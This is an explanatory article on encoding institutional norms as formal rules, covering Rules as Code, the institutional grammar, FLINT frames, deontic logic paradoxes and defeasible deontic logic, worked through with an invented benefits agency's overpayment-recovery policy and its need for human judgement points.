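# Encoding institutional norms as formal rules with mandatory human judgement points

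## Institutional norms and what it means to encode them

Encoding an institutional norm means writing it in a formal language that a computer can execute. Tax software has worked this way for years. Governments and companies now want to do the same with benefit rules, contracts and the policies that govern AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). The work draws on law, logic and software engineering. Much of the difficulty arises because institutions write their norms for people, who fill gaps from experience and know when to ask a superior, whereas a program does neither unless a programmer has provided for it.

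A norm is a standard for what someone must, may or must not do, or for what counts as what, within an institution. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) defines an institution as sets of roles, actions and artifacts (the objects that matter to it), together with the norms that connect them. The paper's example is football, whose norms refer to "the goalkeeper" and "the goal". The players settle separately who keeps goal and which objects serve as posts, a step the paper calls grounding. The same norms therefore work for children in a meadow with two trees for goal posts and for robots at a tournament. A program that applies a benefits agency's policy also needs grounding. If the policy refers to "an officer", the program needs a staff list to establish which employees are officers.

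### Duties, powers and definitions

The most familiar norms regulate conduct. They include obligations (a buyer must pay the seller), prohibitions (a referee must not play in the match) and permissions (someone with a licence may drive). Deontic logic studies these three notions.

A power is the capacity, under an institution's rules, to change what others must or may do. A shop manager uses a power when she tells a cashier to close the till, whereas the cashier can ignore a customer who says the same thing. The manager's instruction is an order because it comes from someone with a power and creates a new obligation for a particular person. Discretion is the authority to choose among outcomes the rules allow. For example, a teacher who may extend a deadline for a pupil who has been ill follows the school's rules whether or not she extends it.

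Other norms are constitutive rules, which make one thing count as another within an institution, as when a signed form counts as an application or a ball over the line counts as a goal. Nobody can obey or break such a rule, but rules of conduct depend on it. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, shows this dependence in two lines of code. The first gives anyone with a signed contract the status of employee, and the second gives employees permission to enter the office, so a program given only the signature derives the permission in two steps. Because the lines are separate, if the institution later decides that trainees count as employees, a programmer changes one definition and every rule about employees then applies to trainees.

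### Precise rules and standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a precise rule that anyone with a reliable speedometer can apply. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, so the driver, the police officer and eventually the court have to work out what it requires on a wet night. General words like "reasonable" have open texture, which means that how they apply to some cases is unsettled.

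*Responsible automatically processable regulation* (Guitton, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from traffic law. A driver who wants to overtake needs "a suitable gap" in front of the other vehicle, but the law doesn't specify a distance. A program that drives a car needs a distance for every speed and all weather conditions, so whoever writes the program has to choose them. Guitton and colleagues warn that unchecked vagueness tends to lead coders to interpret the law ad hoc. They recommend that several people with different backgrounds first read the text independently, mark the vague passages and write down what they think the words mean.

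Some standards are imprecise for good reason. Mohun and Roberts (2020), in *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper on government rulemaking, give the example of a law against hate speech, whose details have to settle over time as people apply it to particular cases. But they add that in a digital setting somebody ends up translating every rule into precise terms anyway. A contractor's programmer probably chooses any threshold that the legislature left open.

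### From symbolic logic to Rules as Code

Allen (1957), in *Symbolic Logic*, proposed that lawyers borrow six connectives from logic, among them "and", "not" and two kinds of "or", and lay out statutes and contracts as numbered conditions above a line with the consequences below it. He wanted to help drafters avoid unintended ambiguity. Legislatures often provide that establishing a certain fact has a legal consequence. Courts sometimes read this as a plain "if", so that other facts may lead to the same consequence, and sometimes as "if and only if", so that nothing else does. Allen marked the first reading with a single line and the second with a double line. The number of possible readings grows quickly with length, and by his count a sentence with two conditions and two consequences can stand for any of at least twenty different pairs of simpler rules.

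Allen wanted to keep some imprecision. He kept a third form, the ordinary words "if P then Q", for legislatures that prefer to let the courts choose between the two readings. He also accepted "reasonable" as a word that drafters use on purpose to keep a provision flexible. Most later work has also had to distinguish intentional vagueness from vagueness worth removing.

Almost thirty years later, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) described the experiment that people in the field still cite most. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, they translated most of the statute into the logic behind Prolog, a programming language built on rules of the form "A if B and C". Given a question, Prolog works backwards from the conclusion to the facts it needs. The first rule made a person a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom, on or after the day the Act came into force,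 to a parent who was then a citizen or settled there. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. By December a small microcomputer was running some 150 rules on how people acquire citizenship, and the team put the complete Act at about 500 rules.

The work proceeded by trial and error. The team first treated "parent" as a simple relation between two people. They then reached a later section under which a child born outside marriage can become legitimate when the parents marry, so they had to add a date to every rule that mentioned a parent.

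Two techniques that Sergot and colleagues used matter for any policy that calls for judgement. The Act leaves phrases such as "good character" undefined, so the program could assume that the condition held and include it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." Another clause let the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances. For this clause the team wrote two rules, one for the ordinary case and one that applies only if the Secretary of State has decided that it should.

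The result may carry over to other law less well than its fame suggests. The Nationality Act is mostly constitutive, meaning that it defines who counts as a citizen and seldom regulates what people do. The team chose it partly because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law yet. The provisions they left untranslated were mostly amendments to other Acts, repeals, offences and decisions at the Secretary of State's discretion, where one would expect to find duties and powers.

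Governments came to the idea through online services. The Service Innovation Lab's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* describes a three-week experiment in New Zealand in early 2018, in which legislative drafters, policy analysts, business-rules specialists and a software developer tried to write existing statutes as prose and code at the same time. They found this difficult with laws that were not designed for it. Code seemed worthwhile where a law involves a calculation, depends on factual information or prescribes a process that people repeat often. The team told drafters to distinguish factual conditions such as age from legal ones such as reasonableness, and to put uncertain elements as low in the decision structure as possible so that they would not make everything after them uncertain. Sergot and colleagues had earlier found that the Nationality Act was structured this way,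 with vague phrases only at the lowest level of detail.

The New Zealand team also coined the name Rules as Code. As Mohun and Roberts describe it, the aim is for a government to publish an official version of its rules that machines can act on, alongside the prose version, so that agencies and companies no longer each make their own translation. GovCMS's *Introducing Rules as Code*, an Australian government guide, gives web forms as a typical use, where people enter their details and the coded rules produce an immediate response. In 2020 Mohun and Roberts knew of no government that had adopted the approach on a large scale, and they recorded doubts about using it for rules that need much human judgement. In Germany, at least, the approach is still at the trial stage. According to Hesse (2026), in *Gesetze als Programmcode*, the country's federal and state digital ministers have agreed on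 a three-year "Law as Code" project, which will also involve municipalities and should start in early 2027.

### Rules for AI agents

AI agents are a newer reason to encode norms. Wiles argues that people can govern a system without understanding its reasoning, provided they state what it must, may and must not do, and then check whether it complied. He demonstrates this with a robotic guard dog whose contract is written in code and extends into the dog's operating program, so that an auditor can trace each action to a rule.

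Language models can also do the encoding, with mixed results. Wiles had GPT-4, a model from 2023, translate English legal statements into his formalism. Three of the four translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong norm, two of them by placing the obligation on the wrong people. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but better models will not remove ambiguity in the law itself. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, asked nine leading models to encode ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to search for cases on which any two encodings gave different answers. Encodings that matched in most of their structure still disagreed on many cases. For example, the models split on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a law enforcement system that sorts people by race from biometric data, and legal commentators are divided on the same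 point. Some of these disagreements are therefore different readings of an unclear text, and an encoder who picks one is interpreting the law.

Jersey's legislative drafters have explored a different role for the language model. In their scheme, a person uses a separate reasoning system through a chatbot (States Assembly, 2026).

### An illustration: recovering overpayments

The example here is an invented benefits agency with a six-clause policy on recovering money it paid out by mistake. This kind of recovery has a bad history, since Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated calculation to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients.

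1. The agency must recover overpayments above $200.
2. It must not begin recovery until 28 days after written notice.
3. An officer may waive recovery that would cause serious hardship.
4. If recovery begins early, the agency must repay what it took within 7 days.
5. A team leader may order an officer to recover a debt.
6. An officer must refuse an unlawful order and report it.

Clause 1 is an obligation and clause 2 is a prohibition. Both depend on constitutive rules that the policy omits, such as what counts as an overpayment and whether an email counts as written notice. Clause 4 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises because somebody has broken another norm, here clause 2. Clause 5 confers a power, and each use of it produces an order that binds one officer.

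In the style of the Nationality Act program, clause 1 of the illustration goes into code almost as it stands:

```
the agency must recover debt d
    if d is an overpayment
    and the amount of d is more than $200
```

Even so, Allen's question of whether "if" means "if and only if" comes up immediately. Under a plain "if", some other rule might still oblige the agency to recover a debt of $150, which "if and only if" would rule out. The encoder has to choose a reading or ask the agency.

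Clause 3 gives an officer discretion and ties it to a standard, "serious hardship". The two-rule device for the Secretary of State would fit here: one rule requires recovery, and another lifts the requirement if an officer has waived it. But for exceptions, Sergot and colleagues generally let the program treat whatever it could not prove as false. If the agency's system did the same with its case records, it could not distinguish a file that no officer had opened from one on which an officer had considered a waiver and decided against it, and recovery would go ahead in both cases. A human judgement point would prevent this, because it is a step at which the system may not proceed until an authorised person has decided. Sending a case from the automated rules to that step is called a referral. The policy leaves open whether every debt needs a referral or only those with some sign of hardship.

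Clause 6 imposes a refusal duty, an obligation not to carry out certain orders, usually joined to a duty to report them. A bus driver has such a duty when a dispatcher orders her to drive with failed brakes. In the illustration, if a team leader orders an officer to start recovery ten days after notice, the order breaches clause 2, and a program can detect the breach by counting days. An order to pursue only debtors of one nationality would be unlawful for a reason that none of the six clauses covers, so a program containing only those clauses would not detect it.

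Anyone who wants to run the policy as software therefore has to work out which clauses can run as code, where a person must decide, and what the code leaves out. The last is the hardest to check by watching the system work. If the programmer had forgotten clause 3, the other five would still run without producing an error.

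## Breaking a written norm into parts a program can use

An encoder is less likely to leave out a clause if they work through the text in a fixed order before writing any code. They choose the authoritative text, mark each norm in it, split each norm into parts, list the facts a program would need, and record each choice of interpretation. In *Building a framework for norms and rules*, Van Doesburg (2025) adds a first step, stating the task, because deciding new cases and auditing old ones may require different texts. He also expects people to move back and forth between steps, because reading the sources often changes their view of the task.

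### The text and its norms

The Dutch General Administrative Law Act dates from 1994 and has had more than 300 versions. Its official source is the original act plus every published amendment, not the consolidated text that people consult. Van Doesburg therefore proposes storing each sentence of a source separately, with its version, the dates it takes effect and expires, any retroactive effect, and the territory where it applies. He keeps these dates with the source text and not with the encoding. A criminal penalty, for example, applies from the day the law enters into force, even if nobody interprets it until later.

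Suppose the agency in the illustration raised the threshold in clause 1 from $150 to $200 on 1 July. In August an officer discovers a $180 overpayment from June. The agency must recover it under the old version but not under the new one. Somebody has to decide which version applies, and a program that holds only the current policy will apply the new one without anyone noticing there was a choice.

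The next step is to find the norms. In *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, a manual for one of the two methods described below, Frantz and Siddiki (2020) advise reading the whole document first and sorting it into preamble, definitions and instructions. A norm often doesn't correspond to exactly one sentence. A sentence that tells farmers to "establish and maintain" certain living conditions for livestock contains two obligations, and coding is easier if each gets its own entry. Passive sentences tend to leave out who acts. In "Notifications of compliance must be sent to farmers", the coder has to infer that the certifier sends them, and puts "certifier" in square brackets to mark the inference.

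Some nouns imply actions. Clause 2 of the illustration mentions "written notice", so somebody must give notice, but none of the six clauses assigns that task to anyone.

### The institutional grammar

Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published the institutional grammar in 1995. According to Siddiki, Brady and Frantz (2023), in *The Institutional Grammar*, they wanted a common set of building blocks for describing institutions of different kinds. Frantz and Siddiki later revised it, partly because coders had no sensible way to record constitutive rules. In the revised version, a norm that regulates conduct has up to six parts:

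- **Attributes:** the person or organisation that acts, with any description of them.
- **Deontic:** must, may or must not.
- **Aim:** the action.
- **Object:** whatever or whoever the action affects.
- **Context:** when the norm applies, and any limits on how the action happens.
- **Or else:** the consequence of a breach.

Every such norm needs attributes, an aim and a context. If the text gives no context, the coder writes "under all conditions". Context comes in two kinds: activation conditions, which determine when the norm applies, and execution constraints, which qualify the action. If farmers must count their stock "at the close of market each day", the closing of the market triggers the obligation. If they must count it "daily", the obligation always applies and "daily" specifies how often they must count.

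The "or else" part is itself a complete norm with its own actor, so coders can chain norms together. In one of Frantz and Siddiki's examples, organic farmers must follow the regulations, or else certifiers must suspend or revoke the farmers' certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifiers' accreditation.

Constitutive rules have different parts, mainly the thing the rule defines, the defining verb and the properties. In the rule that "effluent" means water flowing out of a treatment process, the thing defined is "effluent", the verb is "means", and the properties are given by the description of the water.

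Applied to the first three clauses of the illustration, the grammar gives this table, with inferred words in square brackets:

| Part | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | the agency | [the agency] | an officer |
| Deontic | must | must not | may |
| Aim | recover | begin | waive |
| Object | overpayments above $200 | recovery | recovery that would cause serious hardship |
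| Context | [under all conditions] | until 28 days after written notice | [under all conditions] |
| Or else | none | clause 4 | none |

Nearly every word in the table comes from the policy, so a lawyer can check it against the text in a minute or two. Clause 3 is harder to classify because it arguably both permits someone to act and gives someone authority. Under one of the codebook's tests, permitting action makes a statement regulative, and under another, giving authority makes it constitutive. Frantz and Siddiki allow coders to record such a statement in both forms.

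### Acts, facts and duties

A group of Dutch researchers starts from actions in their language FLINT, short for "formal language for the interpretation of sources of norms". Van Doesburg and van Engers (2020), in *Guidelines for NMAS Applied to Calculemus-FLINT*, list several applications to real law. In one, they extracted the tasks of the Dutch immigration service from the Aliens Act. Another concerned a dispute over whether the tax administration could treat an objection as withdrawn based on a telephone call.

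*The FLINT Ontology* (Breteler, van Gessel and colleagues, 2023) defines the building blocks of the FLINT language, called frames. A frame is a form with slots to fill in, and it can link to the words it interprets.

An act frame has slots for the actor, the action, the object, the recipient, the precondition that makes the act valid, and the facts or duties that the act creates or ends. A fact frame holds something that can be true or false, and encoders can combine facts with "and", "or" and "not". A duty frame has a holder, who must do something, and a claimant, to whom the holder owes that duty. Every duty needs at least one act that creates it and one that ends it, because otherwise it would never apply or nobody could fulfil it.

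Breteler and colleagues tried this on three library rules: members without outstanding fines can borrow books, borrowers must return them, and failure to return a book results in a fine. Lending a book creates a duty to return that same book, and returning it ends the duty. The rules don't include an act of giving a fine, but in FLINT nothing changes unless somebody acts, so the team had to add one. They also noticed that the rules don't specify how late a book must be to incur a fine.

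In the illustration, FLINT frames for the same three clauses might look like this, with a question mark for each slot that the policy leaves empty:

```
Duty: recover an overpayment above $200        (clause 1)
    holder        the agency
    claimant      ?
    created by    ?
    ended by      [collecting the debt], [waiving recovery]

Act: begin recovery                            (clause 2)
    actor         the agency
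    recipient     [the person who was overpaid]
    precondition  written notice given AND 28 days passed
    creates       [recovery under way]

Act: waive recovery                            (clause 3)
    actor         an officer
    recipient     [the person who was overpaid]
    precondition  recovery would cause serious hardship
    ends          [the duty to recover]
```

For clause 1, the grammar produced a complete column, but FLINT produced two gaps. The more serious gap is the act that creates the duty, which is establishing that an overpayment took place. The policy doesn't specify whether an officer does this or a computer does it by comparing records. An encoder using only the grammar could miss this question.

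Clause 2 is a prohibition in the grammar and a precondition in FLINT. If the agency starts taking money on day ten, the grammar's version records a breach, with clause 4 as the consequence. The FLINT version records only that the act was invalid, so clause 4 has nothing to refer to until the encoder adds a fact such as "the agency took money early". Van Doesburg and van Engers would want that fact in the model, since they hold that a system in which nobody can break a norm is not a normative system.

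The results for clause 3 differ most. The grammar's basic form records "must recover" and "may waive recovery" with no link between them, so a programmer working from the table might build a system that logs a waiver and keeps deducting money. Frantz and Siddiki do have a more detailed level of coding that lets the analyst add such links. In FLINT the link is part of the frame, because the encoder has to fill in what a waiver ends. Neither method settles what "serious hardship" means.

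FLINT seems the better preparation for software because it reveals missing actors and effects early, but it requires more interpretation. Most of the bracketed entries above are inferences, and the agency's lawyers might reject any of them. An agency could reasonably use the grammar first, to check that no clause is missing, and then write the frames. Van Doesburg designed his framework to hold interpretations of the same sentence made with different methods, so the agency could keep both.

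Frames are still not a program, and Van Doesburg concedes that he has no general model yet for turning a literal interpretation into an executable one. *Automating Compliance in Government Organisations using eFLINT* (2024) describes a related language, eFLINT, for writing norms as executable specifications, including powers to give or remove permissions and duties.

A program also needs facts and small rules that the legislation does not provide. *Wetsanalyse*, a Dutch book on analysing legislation for this purpose, gives consistency checks and rounding rules as examples. In the illustration, the list of facts for clauses 1 to 3 would include the amount of the overpayment, the date and form of the notice, and any decision on a waiver. An overpayment of $200.40 is above the threshold, but if the payment system rounds to whole dollars before comparing, the amount becomes exactly $200 and the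 agency does not pursue it.

### Sentences with more than one reading

Both methods require the encoder to decide how the parts of a sentence fit together, and ordinary sentences often leave this open. *When policies are written by humans*, a blog post by a researcher who codes policies with the institutional grammar, compares two job advertisements. Both invite applications from "persons with the following qualifications", but one lists five years of experience, three letters of reference and up-to-date certifications, while the other lists a Ph.D., a J.D. and an M.A. Applicants need everything on the first list and only one item from the second, but the wording and layout do not show this. Readers also know that six years of experience is acceptable, whereas a fourth letter of reference might get the application sent back.

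When "and" and "or" occur in one sentence, the grouping can decide a case. Suppose the agency in the illustration adds this sentence to its policy: "The agency may demand full repayment at once from anyone who has moved abroad or stopped claiming and owes more than $1,000." It has two readings:

```
(moved abroad OR stopped claiming) AND owes more than $1,000

moved abroad OR (stopped claiming AND owes more than $1,000)
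```

If a woman has moved abroad and owes $300, the agency may not demand everything at once under the first reading, but it may under the second. Most programming languages evaluate "and" before "or", so a programmer who types the conditions in the order of the sentence, without brackets, gets the second reading and may not know there was another.

Even specialists can classify an "unless" clause inconsistently. Siddiki and colleagues analyze a rule that requires owners of wastewater plants to submit a maintenance plan within a year, unless the plant has an exception. They code the "unless" clause as an activation condition when they list the parts of the rule, but as an execution constraint when they mark up the same sentence inline. This may be a slip, but the difference would matter in software. If the clause is an activation condition, the obligation never applies to the owner of an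 exempt plant, but if it is an execution constraint, the obligation covers every owner and a program might report the exempt one as late.

A rule can be disabled if its cross-references are encoded inconsistently. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) used language models to encode part of an Australian telecommunications code. Under one provision, a supplier may close a complaint if the customer consents or if the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a suitable condition for "has complied with clause (c)", but didn't use it when they encoded clause (c) itself. No rule could make the condition true, so the encoded provision could never allow a supplier to close a complaint on that ground.

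Following a reference can also change how a coder classifies a norm. Frantz and Siddiki discuss a paragraph that exempts traces of genetically modified material from the rest of its section. A coder who looks only at that sentence will probably call it constitutive, since it determines what other rules cover. Another coder might follow the reference and rewrite the sentence as a norm about what organic businesses may do. Frantz and Siddiki want a project to choose between these approaches before coding starts, because otherwise its coders will produce inconsistent results.

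### Recording the choices

Van Doesburg's frames have slots for a version, a date, the editor's name and role, and a link to the source. Editors can attach comments, explanations, questions, answers and suggestions. If two people disagree, they first compare their versions to find exactly where they differ, then settle the point through discussion, mediation or a decision by someone with authority. He separates the task, the sources and the interpretations partly to make these differences easier to find.

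For the illustration, one record might read:

```
Source      clause 1, version of 1 July: "overpayments above $200"
Question    does the threshold apply to each overpayment or to the total?
Chosen      each overpayment
Rejected    the total a person owes
Decided by  the agency's policy lawyer, 3 August
Reason      the agency sends a separate notice for each overpayment
```

Someone with two overpayments of $150 owes $300. The agency does not have to recover any of it under the chosen reading, but would have to recover all of it under the rejected one. If the person or an auditor later questions the outcome, the record shows who chose the reading and why. Without that record, they would find only a comparison with 200 in the code.

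When a team can't agree on one reading of a norm, Guitton and colleagues recommend that it document the disagreement and, if it goes ahead, build all the proposed readings into the system. The interface can warn users that another interpretation is possible.

### Who does the work, and how long it takes

Keeping lawyers and programmers apart loses much of this information. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for statutes, describes how French government agencies build legal software. Lawyers write a long specification in ordinary language that is supposed to settle every question of interpretation. Programmers in another department then turn the specification into code, often without looking at the statute. If the specification contains an unclear "or", the programmer resolves it alone. *Catala* proposes that lawyers sit with the programmers and review the code as it is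 written, without having to write any themselves.

The Dutch work has a similar aim. In his doctoral thesis, *Norms and rules* (2026), van Doesburg describes the goal as a shared opinion between lawyers and non-lawyers on what a law means, which can then be the basis for both staff instructions and software. Guitton and colleagues suggest practical questions for any project, including who instructs the developers and where developers turn when in doubt. In the illustration, an officer who handles recoveries should probably join the lawyer and the programmer, since she knows how notices actually go out.

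Even experts can disagree about how to encode the same text. Horner and colleagues recount an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. The coders agreed on only 3% of rules, even when differently worded rules with the same meaning counted as matches. They then settled on a common vocabulary and encoded the provisions again, still separately, and agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. The sample is small, but the shared vocabulary evidently helped a great deal, while leaving around half the rules or more in dispute.

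The work is also slow. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder can encode only 4 to 5 pages a day, and that burnout is a serious concern. They call the figure anecdotal, drawn from many large encoding projects, and cite a 2025 experiment by Cristani and colleagues as confirming it. At that pace, one person would need between three and four working weeks to encode the whole British Nationality Act, whereas Sadri needed two months for about two-thirds of it. Meetings to settle disputed readings probably add to the time, and each amendment means redoing some of the work. Language models can draft encodings far faster, but somebody still has to choose between their rival readings.

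## Choosing a logic for duties, permissions, prohibitions and exceptions

Once an agency has settled what each clause means, the encoder has to choose a logic, which determines what a program may conclude from the clauses together. Suppose the agency in the illustration starts collecting a debt too early. From the same clauses and facts, a program using one well-known logic would derive a contradiction, while a program using another would conclude that the agency owes a refund.

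### Standard deontic logic

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded modern deontic logic in 1951, and later logicians developed his ideas into a system known as standard deontic logic. It adds one symbol to ordinary logic. O p means "it is obligatory that p", where p stands for a sentence such as "the agency sends a notice". Two definitions then give prohibition and permission:

```
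F p  =  O(not p)         p is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory
P p  =  not O(not p)     p is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory
```

Besides the laws of ordinary logic, the system has three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents in this form, apart from the wording:

```
K    if O(if p then q), then: if O p then O q
D    if O p, then not O(not p)
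N    if logic alone proves p, then O p
```

D rules out conflicting duties, so if the agency must send a notice, it cannot also have a duty not to send it. N is mostly a technical convenience.

Logicians explain the system using ideal worlds, which are possible worlds where everybody does all that they must. A thing is obligatory if it happens in all of these worlds, permitted if it happens in at least one, and forbidden if it happens in none. D is the assumption that at least one such world exists. If p and its opposite were both obligatory, that world would have to contain both, which is impossible.

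A short proof shows how the principles work. Suppose q follows from p by logic alone. Then a duty to do p brings with it a duty to do q:

```
1   if p then q            logic alone proves this
2   O(if p then q)         from 1 by N
3   if O p then O q        from 2 by K
```

So if the agency must send a notice and an explanation, it must send a notice. People reason about rules this way every day, but the same proof has some strange consequences.

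### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. People find nothing contradictory in this story, but expressing it in standard deontic logic produces a contradiction.

The illustration has the same structure if we add this sentence to the policy: "If the agency waits, it must not pay a refund." Let w mean that the agency waits 28 days after notice, and r that it refunds what it took.

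```
1   O w                       clause 2
2   O(if w then not r)        the added sentence
3   if not w, then O r        clause 4
4   not w                     fact: collection began on day 10
5   if O w then O(not r)      from 2 by K
6   O(not r)                  from 1 and 5
7   O r                       from 3 and 4
8   not O(not r)              from 7 by D
9   contradiction             6 and 8
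```

In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program built this way could prove that the debtor owes a million dollars, even though the policy is sensible.

One repair is to write clause 4 in the same form as line 2, as O(if not w then r). This removes the contradiction, but the program can no longer derive a duty to refund from the early start, which was the point of the clause. The rewritten clause also adds nothing to clause 2. "If w, then (if not w then r)" is a truth of logic, so the rewritten clause follows from O w alone by the short proof above. The same proof works with any statement in place of r, so it also yields O(if not w then the agency paints its office green).

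Another repair is to give up D and accept that duties can conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why this fails. Lines 6 and 7 still stand, and the remaining principles then make every act both obligatory and forbidden. They also yield O(w and r), a duty both to wait and to refund the money taken by not waiting, which philosophers call the pragmatic oddity.

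Logicians now largely agree that conditional duties need a form of their own, written O(r | not w) and read "given that the agency has not waited, it must refund". On one version of the ideal-worlds picture, this duty holds if the agency refunds in the best of the worlds where it has not waited.

They differ on when a reader may drop the condition. Under factual detachment, the duty to refund applies once the agency has in fact failed to wait. Under deontic detachment, a duty to wait is enough to trigger whatever the agency must do if it waits, even when it doesn't wait. Accepting both without limits brings the contradiction back. Wiles gives an example of how deontic detachment can go wrong. If a man ought to exercise every day and, when he does, ought to eat a lot, deontic detachment wrongly implies that he ought to eat a lot even if he never exercises. Input/output logic, the formalism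 that Wiles implements, represents a norm as a pair of a condition and a conclusion. One of its rules repairs the inference by keeping the two duties together, so that the man ought to exercise and eat a lot.

Software for an agency needs some factual detachment, because an officer has to know what the agency owes today. But unlimited factual detachment has a counterexample. Suppose that if Doe is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. Even if he is going to kill her, it seems wrong to conclude that he has a duty to kill her gently while he could still refrain. Some logicians therefore detach the duty only once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it. This suits clause 4 well, since nothing the agency does on day 11 can undo a deduction on day 10.

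Some cases have no such order in time. In an example Wiles takes from the literature, a cottage must not have a fence or a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. While the dog lives there, its owner must build the fence that the general rule forbids. Wiles's program does not yet handle this kind of reasoning.

### Ross's paradox and the trouble with permissions

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. The short proof applies because "the letter is mailed" implies "the letter is mailed or burned". Someone who burns the letter still breaches the original duty, so the result does no harm as long as the program keeps that duty. It becomes a problem if one part of a system passes only the derived duty to another. An officer's task list might then read "send the notice or delete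 the file", and she could clear the task by deleting the file. The safe design is to store the norms the institution issued and derive consequences from them only when someone needs an answer.

Permissions raise the opposite problem, because people infer more from them than the logic allows. A guest who hears "you may sleep on the sofa bed or in the guest room" concludes that either is fine. In standard deontic logic, P(sofa or guest room) requires only that one of them is. It is tempting to add the missing inference as a new principle, but the 2010 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* shows what happens:

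```
1   P p                             given
2   P(p or q)                       from 1, for any q at all
3   if P(p or q), then P p and P q  the new principle
4   P q                             from 2 and 3
```

In the free choice problem, a rule that lets the agency send a letter also implies that it may seize the debtor's car. Encoders can avoid this by splitting a sentence that offers a choice before formalizing it, so "The debtor may pay by card or by bank transfer" becomes two permissions, one for each payment method.

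A deeper difficulty is that the definition of P treats permission as only the absence of a prohibition. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes weak permission, where the rules do not prohibit an act, from strong permission, where a rule expressly allows it. Strong permissions usually work as exceptions, as on a sign that reads "No admittance. Authorised personnel only". They can also stop later prohibitions from taking effect. Suppose a statute expressly lets debtors bring a friend to an interview, and the agency later issues a circular that keeps third parties out. A program can set the express permission against the circular, which it could not do if the statute merely did not prohibit bringing a friend.

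*From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three grades of permission for AI agents and other software that may act only with permission. Explicit permissions are those the designer wrote down, implicit permissions follow from them by logic, and tacit permissions exist only because nothing prohibits the act. The paper's logic ranks one possible situation above another if it satisfies all the same explicit permissions and at least one more. An act is implicitly permitted if it occurs in at least one of the best situations.

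The grade that should count depends on who is acting. In many legal systems, a citizen may do whatever the law does not forbid, but an official needs a legal basis to act. The illustration's policy does not mention phoning debtors at work. If a program treats these calls as permitted for that reason, it applies the citizen's standard to the agency.

### Defeasible deontic logic

A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. Defeasible deontic logic, which Governatori and others have developed since the 2000s, combines such rules with duties and permissions. It is also the logic that Horner and colleagues asked language models to write. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023), which uses the underlying logic, defines a theory as a set of facts, a set of rules and a ranking between rules. In more detail, the parts are as follows:

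- Facts are statements that nobody disputes, such as the amount of a payment.
- Strict rules have no exceptions. They suit definitions, such as the rule that a debt of $500 is above $200.
- Defeasible rules give a conclusion that normally follows but that contrary evidence can block.
- Defeaters can block a conclusion but never prove one. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a defeater frees premium customers with special orders from a seven-day payment deadline, without setting another deadline.
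- The superiority relation lists which rule wins when two conflict.

To prove a conclusion, a program looks for a rule that supports it and whose conditions all hold. It then checks that every rule for the opposite conclusion either has a condition that does not hold or is overridden by a stronger rule whose conditions do hold. If two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, the program draws neither conclusion. For example, one rule may forbid vehicles to enter a park and another may require them to enter in an emergency. Without a ranking, the program finds no duty for an ambulance to enter or to stay out.

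The deontic part labels each rule O for an obligation or P for a permission. A permission to do something defeats a weaker duty not to do it, but a permission to act and a permission not to act can both hold. A breach does not create a contradiction, because "the agency must wait" and "the agency did not wait" can both be true.

The symbol ⊗ chains a duty to the one that arises from its breach. The rule "a ⊗ b" makes a obligatory, and makes b obligatory if someone breaches a.

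In this notation, the illustration's clauses on recovery look like this, with => for a defeasible rule and ~> for a defeater:

```
c1   overpayment, above $200              =>O   recover
c2   overpayment                          =>O   not start ⊗ refund within 7 days
d2   overpayment, 28 days since notice    ~>    start
c3   serious hardship, officer waived     =>P   not recover

c3 is stronger than c1
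```

Clause 4 is the second link of c2 because it applies only when the agency breaches clause 2. After 28 days, the defeater d2 lifts the ban on starting, but it doesn't oblige the agency to start that day. "Recover" means collecting the debt at some point, and "start" means beginning now. If the encoder had used one word for both, c1 and c2 would cancel each other out during the ban.

Here are three cases, all with an overpayment of $500:

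| Case | What the program does | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30, no waiver | c1 applies. The only rule against it is c3, which fails because no officer has waived recovery. d2 blocks the ban on starting. | The agency must recover the debt and may now start. |
| Day 30, an officer found serious hardship and waived recovery | c1 and c3 both apply, and c3 is stronger. | The agency does not have to recover the debt. |
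| Day 10, collection has already started | c2 applies, and d2 fails because 28 days have not passed. The early start breaches the first link, so the second takes effect. | The agency must refund what it took within 7 days. It must still recover the debt later. |

The sentence that caused the contradiction in Chisholm's puzzle does not cause one here. As a defeasible rule, it requires the agency not to pay a refund if it has waited, so it does not apply in the third case, where the agency has not waited.

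But ranking c3 above c1 does not solve the problem of the unopened file, because the program discards c3 whenever the facts contain no waiver.

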